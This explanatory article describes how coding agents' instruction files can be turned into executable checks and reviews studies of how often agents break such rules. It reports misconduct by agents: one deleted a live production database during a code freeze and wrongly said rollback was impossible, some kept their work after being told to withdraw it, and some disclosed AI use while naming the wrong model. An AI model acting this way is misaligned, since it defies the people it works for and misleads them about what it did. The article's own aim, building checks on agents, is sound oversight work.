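# Turning written instructions for coding agents into executable checks

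## Instruction files and executable checks

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Many projects now keep an instruction file for these agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which lists in ordinary prose which commands to use, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone. The file can't force an agent to follow these instructions. An executable check is a program outside the model that examines code, a command or a record of the agent's actions to determine whether the agent followed one rule.

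### The loop and the harness

A language model only turns text into text, so a coding agent runs it inside an ordinary program called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and other material and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a message with no tool call.

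In simplified form, a tool call that asks for a new package looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": { "command": "npm install date-fns", "workdir": "/app" }
}
```

The model cannot install anything itself. It outputs a request, and the harness starts the process. Another program can run between these two steps and refuse the request, regardless of why the model made it.

### How the file reaches the model

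The instruction file is added to the prompt as text. Codex's prompt begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and some general instructions. Next come a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may touch), the project's own instructions, a note of the current folder and finally the user's request. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* also places the contents of AGENTS.md above the request. Each message has a role that indicates its priority. Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The project's instructions have the "user" role, so they have the same priority as the request.

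Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. It concatenates the CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it, so a file in a lower folder adds to the others rather than replacing them. If two rules contradict each other, the model may follow either.

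Once an instruction file is loaded, its rules are a few hundred words among many thousands. Microsoft (2026) warns on its .NET blog that every line of the file competes for attention with the task, the code, tool output and the conversation so far. This competition increases as the agent works, because the harness keeps appending results while the file stays the same length. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder, but it reloads one in a subfolder only when the agent next reads a file there. A rule can therefore be missing from the prompt for part of a session even though nobody removed it. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines and says that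 agents follow longer files less reliably.

### How common the files are and what they hold

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, took a census of public GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's folder of files together with their history) that had at least 1,000 stars, a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. GitHub's search returned 22,854 of them on 16 October 2026, and 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. The share was 23.2% among projects with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with more than 100,000. It also varied by language, with 40.8% of TypeScript projects having a file, compared with 13.0% of C projects. Including the other formats that Zarzycki looked for, such as GitHub's copilot-instructions.md, raises the overall share only to 29.1%. The census covers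 only popular, active, public projects, and it doesn't show whether agents use the files.

The two file names are converging. In 1,540 of the 2,388 repositories that have both, CLAUDE.md does little more than point to AGENTS.md, and since 18 September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly where no CLAUDE.md exists. GitHub says its own agent, Copilot, accepts either name in features that support agent instructions. According to the AGENTS.md website, which describes the format as a README for agents, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. OpenAI has contributed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, so no single company now controls it.

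Zarzycki treated each repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files as one set. The median set has 818 words, and a tenth of the sets have more than 3,010. Nearly all sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. On average, a little over half of a set's statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or refer the agent to commands and documents. Microsoft (2026) gives examples of project details that a model could not work out by exploring the repository: a folder called `legacy` that is still in production, or generated code that developers must change only through the generator.

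Rules on code conventions and quality appear in 74.4% of sets, rules on building and delivering the software in 72.6%, and rules on how the agent should conduct its work in 67.3%. Documentation, testing and version control each appear in around 60%. The most common single subject is verification before the agent declares the work done, at 49.7%. These topic figures are somewhat uncertain because language models assigned the topics. When Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand without seeing the models' answers, the hand coding matched the models' on subject area only 43 to 50% of the time, and on whether a statement was a rule or a description 82 to 83% of the time.

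Some of the other counts are relevant to whether a program could check the rules. Only 3.5% of directives (Zarzycki's term for any statement with binding force) were classified as vague. That is encouraging, although a rule can be specific and still be hard to check. More than half of the sets contain a rule with an exception, and more than half contain one that applies at a particular moment in the work. And 74.0% of directives give no reason, so a person who turns one into a program has to guess its purpose and therefore which cases it covers.

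### Six rules for an invented application

Take an invented web application for booking meeting rooms, in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with declared types. The code for its screens lives in `src/ui`, the code that talks to the database in `src/db`, and the booking logic between them in `src/services`. The screens consist of components, such as a calendar and a notification panel, and each component saves its settings in the browser under named storage keys. The project's AGENTS.md holds six rules:

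- R1: Use pnpm, not npm.
- R2: Prefer async/await to `.then()`.
- R3: UI code must not import from the database layer.
- R4: Run the tests before committing.
- R5: Do not use another component's storage keys.
- R6: Keep the code clean.

Both programs in R1 install JavaScript packages. R2 concerns two ways of writing code that waits for something slow, such as an answer from a server. In R3, to import is to make one file's code available in another, and the UI, or user interface, is the part of a program that people see. In R4, to commit is to record a set of changes in the project's history.

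Several of the six rules are based on real instructions. R2 and R5 follow the instruction file that Microsoft publishes for its code editor, VS Code, which Sharma (2026) reprints in part in *ContextCov*. The same file describes the editor's code as layers, from a foundation named `base` up to the main application, `workbench`, and R3 is a simpler layering rule. The wording of R1 and R3 is close to Sharma's own examples. R4 resembles "Run `npm test` before committing", which Anthropic recommends as concrete enough to verify. R6 is closer to the lines that Anthropic advises rewriting, such as "Format code properly".

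The six instructions require different evidence to check. A single command can show a breach of R1, and a single line of source code can show a breach of R2. Checking R3 requires knowing which files import which. One command is not enough to show a breach of R4, because whether `git commit` is allowed depends on what ran before it. Checking R5 requires knowing which component owns a key, and R6 does not specify what would count as a breach.

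### A rule in the prompt and a check outside it

Suppose an agent working on the booking application needs a library for handling dates. `npm install` is common in public code, so the model may produce that command even with R1 in its prompt. The rule makes the right command more likely but can't guarantee it. If the harness runs `npm install`, npm writes its own lockfile (a record of exact package versions) next to the one from pnpm, and the two can disagree.

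With a check in place, the command first goes to a small program, which compares it with R1, refuses it and returns a one-line explanation. The harness appends that explanation to the prompt as the result of the tool call, and in the next round the model can request `pnpm add` instead. Because the program doesn't use the conversation, it gives the same result for the same command however long the session has run.

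Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at that point regardless of what the model decides. How much this distinction matters depends on how often agents disregard written instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that agents follow them more often than not, but very unevenly.

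A check is a program that takes code, a command or a record of actions and returns one of four verdicts on a single rule: allow, warn, ask a person, or block. The choice among the last three should depend on how reliably the check can detect a breach. A command that runs npm clearly breaks R1, so a check can block it. A line that seems to read the calendar's settings from inside the notification panel might break R5 or might have a good explanation, so a warning is safer.

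A check can produce a false positive, flagging an agent that followed the rule, or a false negative, missing a violation. The crudest check for R1, which blocks any command containing "npm", produces both. It would block `pnpm install`, the command R1 calls for, because "pnpm" contains "npm". It would also miss `bash setup.sh` when `setup.sh` calls npm. Checking only the first word of the command fixes the false positive, but it still misses the script and also misses `cd web && npm install`.

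Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the rule means. R1, for example, may or may not forbid yarn, a third program for the same job. Sharma reads such rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and another rival, bun, throughout the project. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false positive or make the rule more precise, while false negatives accumulate unnoticed in the code. That is persuasive when a developer is available to override the block, but an agent working alone overnight has nobody to ask, and a wrong block can make it fail the task.

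A check also inherits any mistake in the rule it enforces. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) points out that compilers and tests catch faulty code, but nothing comparable catches a false or outdated line in an instruction file, so review by other people is the only safeguard. In its sample of 2,870 proposed changes that touched instruction files, 71.9% received no substantive review. An outdated rule in prose may do little harm if the model ignores it, but a blocking check built from that rule stops every agent that triggers it.

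### From prose to enforcement

Turning a file of rules into checks takes six stages. The first is extracting the individual rules from the prose, along with whatever the surrounding headings imply about where each one applies. The second is sorting the rules by the evidence they need, which separates R1 from R3 and sets R6 aside. The third is generating the checks, by hand or with a language model. The fourth is validating each check by running it on code and commands already known to follow or break the rule, and counting its mistakes before allowing it to block the agent. The fifth is enforcing the check by installing it where the agent's actions pass through it. The last is measuring whether agents with the checks break fewer rules than agents given only the text, and whether they still finish their tasks.

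ContextCov, which Sharma built at the University of Washington, combines most of these stages. It uses language models to turn an instruction file into checks, most of them short Python programs that developers can read and edit, and runs them on the agent's commands and code. Rules that depend on meaning, such as R5, go to a model judge, a language model that checks whether the agent kept a rule. In ContextCov, this judge can only warn. In Sharma's own trial on 300 programming tasks, the system raised the share of finished changes with no detected violation.

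## Finding which written rules agents break

To turn a rule into a check, someone has to write the check, test it and update it when the project changes, and every false positive delays an agent that did nothing wrong. This work is only worthwhile for rules that agents break, and agents follow many rules without any help. For example, a model trained on large amounts of recent TypeScript will probably write async/await whether or not R2 is in its prompt. It therefore makes sense to measure which rules agents break before writing checks.

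### What agents' commits show

Voria and colleagues measured compliance in real projects. They combined a collection of instruction files with a collection of commits by the agents GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Because instruction files change over time, the researchers matched each commit to the version in force when the agent made it. This gave them 621 versions and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.

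A language model then extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and sorted them by three criteria. An instruction is explicit if the file states it directly, actionable if it describes something concrete that an agent can do, and observable if the files an agent leaves behind show whether it complied. Of the candidates, 10,324 were explicit, 8,726 were also actionable, and 6,552 (44.0%) met all three criteria. The 44.0% figure is too high because the model classified too many instructions as observable. In a sample that Voria and colleagues checked by hand, only 27.7% of the instructions met all three criteria.

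For each of the 6,552 instructions, a second model wrote ten candidate measurement scripts. Each script takes a commit (the changed files before and after, the message and the branch name) and returns whether the commit complies. The model separately wrote ten test pairs per instruction, each with one invented commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. For R2, one commit might add a function that awaits a database call, and the other might add the same function written with `.then()`. A script had to give the right answer on at least two pairs. Because a single script can pass a couple of tests by luck, at least one other script also had to pass 60% or more of the pairs that the best script passed.

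This produced an accepted script for 4,123 instructions, or 62.9%. Rules about architecture (72.5%) and testing (67.5%) did better than average, which suggests that more than formatting rules can be automated. Security rules did worse, at 48.5%. But when Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file says to name components clearly, "as in `RoomCalendar.tsx`", such a script might require that exact file name.

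Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% also reported compliance on commits with no relevant files, as when a script that checks the names of Python functions passes a commit that only edits a settings file. Voria and colleagues therefore ran each script only on commits that touched a type of file found in its test pairs. About half the scripts had no such commits, which left 2,053 instructions to evaluate.

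On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. But they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median instruction applied to three commits and 540 instructions applied to only one. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were still always or never followed.

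Faulty scripts could also produce this pattern. A script that requires one particular file name will fail nearly every commit, and one that passes whatever it can't interpret will pass nearly all of them. Some of the "never followed" rules therefore probably have faulty scripts. The split is good evidence that compliance differs greatly from rule to rule, but weak evidence about any single rule.

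Compliance also varied with the subject of the rule. These are the larger categories, along with architecture:

| Category | Rules evaluated | Mean compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

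When Voria and colleagues dropped rules with few applicable commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant. The low figure for development process, which covers things like commit format and branching, is based on too few rules to be reliable.

Copilot complied most often (66.0%), ahead of Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code, but not over Codex, held up under the stricter test. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the rules each agent was given, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

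The study also does not show what the agents would have done without the files, so an agent that appears to follow a rule may be doing what it always does. But the scripts checked whole files instead of only the changed lines, so they could also attribute existing violations to the agent.

### What commits leave out

A commit records the state of the files but not the steps the agent took. The rule "Run the linter" (a program that scans code for common faults) is explicit and actionable, but a commit looks the same whether or not the agent followed it. Build-and-run instructions made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable rules in Voria's collection, but only 2.9% of those that were also observable.

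For the booking application, commits can therefore show breaches of R2 and R3 and some breaches of R5. They show a breach of R1 only if they include npm's lockfile. They can't show a breach of R4, because code that passes its tests looks the same whether the agent ran them or not.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, recorded everything the agents did up to the commit. They turned the contributor documentation of twelve Python projects into 823 checkers and had agents complete 500 programming tasks, packaging each result as a contribution to the project. They tested four models in two harnesses. The agents solved most of the tasks, but when they had only a link to the documentation and an instruction to read it, they broke 43.1% of the applicable project rules. In the runs that solved the task, 50.3% of the violations appeared only in the record of the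 agent's actions. One of the paper's examples is failing to run the test suite before committing, which R4 forbids.

These checkers are imperfect too. Two reviewers read 150 of them and accepted 87.2%, and Dang and colleagues class 64% of all the checkers as approximations of the rules they check. The exact rates may therefore be somewhat off, but a team that measures only commits is likely to miss a large share of the violations.

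### Whether rewriting the file helps

When agents break a rule, the easiest fix is to edit the instruction file, for example by shortening it or moving the rule to the top. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such changes in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with the model Sonnet 4.6. The deliberately trivial instruction was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. No model wrote that comment in the 1,669 functions produced without an instruction file, so any use of it in the other sessions was due to the file.

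McMillan varied four features of the file one at a time and found no detectable effect from any of them:

- **Length.** Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500.
- **Position.** It was 67.7% with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8% with the rule at the bottom, a gap that chance could explain.
- **Number of files.** It was 67.7% with one file, 68.2% with two and 61.7% with four.
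- **Contradiction.** It was 63.7% without a contradicting instruction in a second file and 64.1% with one.

The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". These favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and twenty to one for contradiction. For position and number of files, the study can only rule out differences larger than about six percentage points.

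Compliance depended far more on the task than on the instruction file. It was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% for each further function. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the finding needs confirming.

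These results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but the rule tested, a one-line comment, is easy to follow, and many real rules are harder. The study also doesn't cover files of several thousand lines or long conversations in which the harness compacts the prompt. Within those limits, rearranging the file probably won't help much when agents keep breaking a rule.

The jump from zero to around 65% shows that instruction files influence agents. According to Voria and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents use the tools named in a file far more often than tools it leaves out, which is encouraging for a rule like R1. The same study found that instruction files raised the cost of running the model by about 20%.

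Accounts of its results on task success differ in emphasis. Voria and colleagues report slightly lower success with model-written files and slightly higher success with developer-written ones. Yang and colleagues, in their study of how people review instruction files, report no significant improvement, and McMillan writes that the files tend to reduce success. On any of these readings, a longer file costs more, even if the added rules have no effect on the agent.

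### Rules that add a step and rules that say stop

Agents break some rules almost every time, whatever the file says. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 open-source repositories and tested four kinds of rule for contributions made with AI: refuse the work because the project bans AI contributions, disclose the use of AI, run the required checks, or hand a particular step to a human.

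Yang and colleagues first had the agents work unaided. In separate runs, they quoted the rule in AGENTS.md. When an agent broke a rule, they also sent it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse banned work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
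| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand over to a human | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |

The last row is based on only nine or ten runs per agent. The other rows show a clear difference between rules that add a step and rules that require the agent to give something up. After a single correction, nearly every agent ran the checks. But GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw its work.

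What a check has to do depends on whether the rule requires or forbids an action. R4 requires an additional step, so a check that refuses the commit and returns "run the tests first" will probably be enough. A rule such as "do not touch the production database" forbids an action, so its check has to prevent that action.

Corrections also have a weakness. Some agents that disclosed their use of AI named the wrong company's model, and a check for disclosure alone would have passed these false disclosures.

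### Why agents break rules

One explanation is that the agent never read the rule. In the unaided runs, Yang and colleagues found that agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 cases (3.5%), and that in 242 of the 248 violations the agent hadn't opened it. These rules were mostly in contributor guides, which harnesses don't load automatically. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that only 28.9% of runs tried to fetch the documentation, although the prompt told agents to consult it, and 12.6% obtained any of the rules.

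Supplying the text solves only part of the problem. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in one local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance with the applicable rules rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, to about 66%. In McMillan's sessions, too, agents evidently had the rule but applied it unevenly, since those that had left out the comment once still added it to 55.0% of later functions. Attention fading over a session could explain this, but McMillan didn't test that.

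Existing code that contradicts the rule is another plausible cause. A model continues the text in front of it, so if every neighbouring file uses `.then()`, that code can outweigh the one line in AGENTS.md that states R2. The evidence is thin. McMillan's lowest compliance, 45.1%, came in the sidebar task, the only one that mainly modified existing code, where the old functions had no `// @tracked` comments to copy. A comparable task that built a new page reached 71.3%. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan declines to conclude that modifying code is harder. A team can test the idea on its own project by comparing compliance in files that already broke the rule with compliance in files that followed it.

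Habits from training probably matter as well. In Dang's experiments, agents followed about 84% of the rules on language and framework style without being shown them, and only one or two points more when given them in a single file. Most of these rules match what programmers do anyway. Git and commit conventions vary more between projects (Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one), and compliance with them rose from about 60% to almost 90% once agents had the text. So written rules help most where a project departs from common practice. These rules are also good candidates for checks, since an agent that loses track of one will fall back on its habits.

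Another proposed cause is that rules conflict with each other. McMillan's experiment is the best evidence on this, and it counts against the idea, at least for one pair of instructions in separate files. A conflict between a rule and the task looks much more serious. An agent asked to fix a bug in a project that bans AI contributions can't both fix the bug and obey the ban, and in the unaided runs it never obeyed the ban. Codex gives the project's rules and the user's request equal priority, so the format doesn't give the rule precedence.

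### Ranking the rules

A team can measure its own rules with a smaller version of Voria's method. It collects recent agent commits, which it can often recognise by a bot account or a co-author line, and matches each one to the version of AGENTS.md in force at the time. Then it writes a short script for each rule that commits can reveal. The script should have three possible results: kept, broken and not applicable. Without the third, commits that have nothing to do with the rule count as compliance. For R1, a rough version needs only a few lines:

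```python
def check_r1(commit):
    if "package-lock.json" in commit.added_files:
        return "broken"          # npm's lockfile
    if "pnpm-lock.yaml" in commit.changed_files:
        return "kept"            # pnpm's lockfile
    return "not applicable"
```

This script misses an agent that runs npm and deletes the lockfile before committing. For R1 and R4, searching the harness's record of tool calls works better, if the team keeps one. Either way, someone should read a sample of the results for each rule before trusting the totals, especially for a rule that agents seem to break every time. The script may be wrong, as many of Voria's accepted scripts were.

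Frequency alone is a poor guide to what to build first, because some violations take a minute to repair and others take a day. Multiplying the number of violations by the average cost of repairing one gives a usable ranking. Suppose the booking application's team examines a month of agent work and finds the following (the numbers are invented):

| Rule | Times it applied | Times broken | Minutes to repair each | Total minutes |
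|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R4: tests before commit | 60 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| R3: no database imports in UI | 25 | 3 | 90 | 270 |
| R5: storage keys | 8 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| R1: pnpm | 10 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| R2: async/await | 40 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

R6 is missing because it is too vague to measure. Agents break R1 more often than any other rule when it applies, but R3 costs the team over three times as much. R2 hardly needs a check. R5's rank is based on a single violation, so it could easily change next month. The ranking can also change when the team switches agents or models, since compliance differs between them.

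Multiplying a violation's frequency by its harm doesn't work for rare disasters. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. Fortune (2025) reported that the user recovered the data by hand after the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

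One case can't show how often agents break a rule, and a clean record in a small project shows little more. After 30 sessions without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 11.6%, the upper limit Yang and colleagues calculate for zero cases in 30. For the booking application, the measurements support building checks for R4 and R3 first. But if the agent can reach the live database, a rule against changing it needs a blocking check before any other rule does, even if no agent has broken it yet.

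## Extracting rules from prose and sorting them

A check enforces one rule, but an instruction file mixes rules with explanations and descriptions of the project, so someone has to separate out the rules before writing checks. A person can do this in a minute for the booking application's six lines. A file of 800 words with nested headings takes more care, because a rule's meaning often depends partly on text outside the sentence that states it.

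### From a Markdown file to standalone rules

ContextCov automates this step. Developers write instruction files in Markdown, a plain-text format in which a line starting with `#` is a heading and a line starting with a hyphen is a list item. ContextCov parses the file into a tree with headings as branches and the smallest pieces of text, such as single list items, as leaves. For each leaf, it records the heading path, the list of all headings above it in the tree.

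Sharma gives the example of an item that reads "Use pytest" under the headings Backend and Testing. Pytest is a program that runs tests written in Python. Suppose the same file also has a part on the frontend, which uses a different test program:

```markdown
# Backend
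## Testing
- Use pytest

# Frontend
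## Testing
- Use Vitest
```

The heading path limits the first item to backend tests. Without it, the item applies to every test in the project, and a check built from it would block the Vitest command that the second item requires, so the agent could never test the frontend.

In the next step, a language model rewrites each leaf as a rule that makes sense without the rest of the file, such as "Run backend tests with pytest". This step can also lose information. In one of Sharma's examples, the line "NEVER use npm run compile", under the heading "Validating TypeScript changes", becomes "Block npm run compile commands". The heading suggests that the author had in mind agents compiling the project to look for errors, but the new rule blocks the command for any purpose. The author may have wanted that, but someone who reads only the new rule can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

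ContextCov then gives each rule an identifier by hashing its heading path and text. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and even a small change to the text almost certainly produces a different string. In outline:

```python
text = " > ".join(heading_path) + "\n" + item
rule_id = sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

When someone edits the instruction file, ContextCov recomputes the identifiers and generates checks only for new ones. This saves model calls and preserves checks that developers have corrected by hand. Because the hash includes the path, moving "Use pytest" from Backend to Frontend gives the item a new identifier even though its wording is the same. Renaming a top-level heading changes the identifier of every rule beneath it.

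A hash of the path and the item can still miss some changes. Authors often put a condition in a sentence above a list, such as "In the payment code". If someone changes that sentence to "In all code", the items below keep their identifiers, and their old checks stay in force. Putting such conditions in headings or in the items themselves is safer.

The finished rule goes into a JSON file, a common format for structured data. For R1, the record might look like this:

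```json
{
  "a41f...": {
    "domain": "PROCESS",
    "original_text": "Use pnpm, not npm.",
    "refined_text": "Block npm commands that install packages",
    "source_file": "AGENTS.md",
    "header_path": ["Rules"],
    "enforcement_level": "block",
    "check_code": "def check(cmd, args, env): ..."
  }
}
```

A developer can read this record, edit the code, or disable the check before it affects an agent. The original and rewritten texts appear side by side, so a reviewer can see what changed.

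### What else the rewriting has to keep

Dang and colleagues used a similar record when they turned contributor documentation into checkers. For each rule, they kept the quoted sentence, a restatement containing a single requirement, the type of evidence that would show a violation, and any condition that triggers the rule. The model that wrote the checkers was given only this record, so anything the extraction left out was also missing from the checker.

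Exceptions are easy to lose this way. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns lasting rules from users' conversational corrections to a coding agent. It stores independent requirements separately but keeps an exception attached to the rule it modifies. If an extractor splits "Use pnpm, except in `tools/`, which still uses npm" at the first comma, the first half forbids npm everywhere and the second half requires it in one folder.

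Some instructions are temporary. TellOnce gives the example of "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", which expires with the task, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" sets a lasting rule. Instruction files also contain temporary rules, such as "Don't change the calendar until the redesign is finished". Since a program can't detect when a redesign is finished, the record needs an end date, or a person has to remember to remove the check.

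Extraction also has to connect the words of a rule to actual names in the project. R3 refers to "UI code" and "the database layer", and neither phrase is the name of a folder. If the model guesses `src/database` when the real folder is `src/db`, the check will run without errors and never find a violation. Adobe's *M2 + M3*, a guide to writing instruction files, includes a prompt that requires the model to add a marker such as `[review: src/config.js:42]` after any rule that contains a specific name, so that a reviewer can confirm the name at that line. If the model can't find such a line, it must replace the name with a request that the maintainers verify it.

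A file's location can also set a rule's scope. Adobe recommends giving a subfolder its own AGENTS.md if its rules differ from the project-wide ones or if it uses different build and test tools. An extractor should therefore include the folder in the rule's path. Otherwise, two files that each contain "Use pytest" under "Testing" would produce identical rules, even though they apply to different parts of the project.

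The last thing to keep is how binding the rule is. Dang and colleagues chose to write checkers only for mandatory rules, leaving out the 166 that the documentation expressed as "should". R2 begins with "Prefer", so it would probably get no check under that policy. ContextCov records an enforcement level for each check, so R2 could produce a warning instead.

### Four kinds of rule

ContextCov sorts the rules by the evidence that would show a violation, and uses a separate generator for each kind. Sharma calls the kinds process (commands), source (source code), deterministic architectural (structure) and semantic architectural (meaning).

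| Kind | What the check examines | What the extraction must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A program, its arguments and its settings, before it runs | The programs to watch and the uses to refuse |
| Source code | The text and syntax tree of one file | The files covered and the pattern to find |
| Structure | The locations of files and the imports between them | The folders or modules and the permitted relations between them |
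| Meaning | A piece of code, its file path and the code around it | The principle, in words, for a model judge |

A parser builds a syntax tree from source code, with constructs such as calls and imports as its nodes. Structural rules can cover file locations as well as imports. One of Sharma's examples requires every file under `src/vs/workbench/` to be in one of several permitted subfolders, which a program can check from the path alone.

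A sorting mistake can be hard to notice. If the model classed R1 as a rule about source code, the resulting check would search TypeScript files for npm and miss the commands that the agent runs. The check would be a valid program, but it would report no violations even when the agent broke the rule.

Some rules also don't fit clearly into any of the four kinds. Zarzycki found rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3% of repositories and rules about the instruction files themselves in 52.7%. An instruction to keep replies short, for example, doesn't concern a command, a file or the project's structure. An extractor limited to these four kinds has to drop such a rule or misclassify it. TellOnce can check some of these rules because it also examines the agent's reply before the user receives it.

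### Sorting the six rules

The booking application's rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Kind | What the extraction must settle |
|---|---|---|
| R1: pnpm | Command | Which npm commands count, and whether yarn and bun do |
| R2: async/await | Source code | Whether the rule covers old code or only new code |
| R3: no database imports in UI | Structure | That the two layers are `src/ui` and `src/db` |
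| R4: tests before commit | Command, with a record of earlier actions | Which command runs the tests |
| R5: storage keys | Meaning | Which component owns which key |
| R6: clean code | None | What the author meant |

R4 doesn't fit ContextCov's command kind well. A command check receives only the program, its arguments and its settings, so it can either block every commit or allow every commit, and neither enforces R4.

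R6, "Keep the code clean", could mean short functions, consistent names or no unused variables, and a program can check each of these. A check that limits functions to 40 lines would take a few minutes to write, but the project's author never set that limit, and an agent could satisfy it by cutting a clear 50-line function into two confusing halves. A model judge would also have to invent its own standard for clean code, and might apply a different one the next day.

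Sharma sees some value in generating a check even for a rule like this. A developer who writes "Ensure a clean architecture" can't see how a model interprets "clean", but generated code makes the interpretation visible, so it's worth showing the author a draft. If the draft forbids unused variables and the author agrees that's what they meant, the team can replace R6 with that rule and sort it as source code. Until then, the draft shouldn't run, because it would enforce a guess about what the author meant.

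### TellOnce's four outcomes

Unlike ContextCov's four kinds, TellOnce's sorting allows for rules that shouldn't get a check. After Zhou and colleagues' system has learned a rule, it assigns one of four outcomes:

- **Program check.** An ordinary program can compute whether the agent complied.
- **Model check.** Deciding requires interpretation, so a language model compares the evidence with written criteria.
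- **Guidance only.** The rule is clear, but the system can't produce a reliable check for it. The agent still receives the rule as text.
- **Inactive.** The meaning of the rule is ambiguous. The agent doesn't receive it, and nothing checks it.

The first outcome covers only rules that apply everywhere and have no conditions or exceptions, and the system supports just three types of program check. One requires certain fields in a structured reply, another enforces a word limit, and the third compares a field of an action, file or reply with a required value. Probably none of the booking application's rules would qualify. R1 comes closest, but it forbids a program in some commands, whereas the third type of check can only require a fixed value. R6 would probably be inactive.

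Zhou and colleagues also don't allow the system to simplify a rule to make it easier to check. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. A simpler rule, "do not change comments", would be easy to check by comparing two versions of a file, but it would flag edits that the user's request allows. If the agent shortened "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections" to "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once", the check would flag the edit even though the reason is still there. It would also flag an agent that removed both the workaround and its comment.

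TellOnce instead gives the rule to a model check with criteria for each possible result. The agent breaks the rule if it keeps the workaround but removes the reason, and follows the rule if it keeps the reason in different words. The rule doesn't apply to edits in other projects or to edits that don't affect such a comment. The result is "unknown" if the check has no copy of the earlier comment to compare. Every check must pass a set of test cases before it becomes active.

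Because of this caution, many rules get a slower, less predictable model check or no check at all. A team that knows its own project can sometimes accept an approximation. For R1, a program that blocks `npm install` misses some violations but catches the common one, and most teams would prefer that to no check. They should record that the check covers only part of the rule, so that nobody treats a pass as proof of compliance.

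The instruction file should also show which rules have no check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files and found that only about 4 to 16% had a matching built-in control, depending on the standard used. Neither the file nor the agent showed which rules had one. A developer could write a rule against reading password files and assume that something enforced it.

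Adobe's guide puts the strict rules in a separate file, INVARIANTS.md, and adds an "Enforced by:" line to each one. Rules without an automatic check get the label `[not yet enforced]`, which gives the team a list of checks still to build. For the booking application, R1 would have its check listed on that line. R6 could stay in AGENTS.md as general advice, or the team could delete it.

### How strictly to read an unclear rule

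Even R1 is ambiguous about yarn and bun, which it doesn't mention. Read literally, "Use pnpm" rules them out, but "not npm" allows them.

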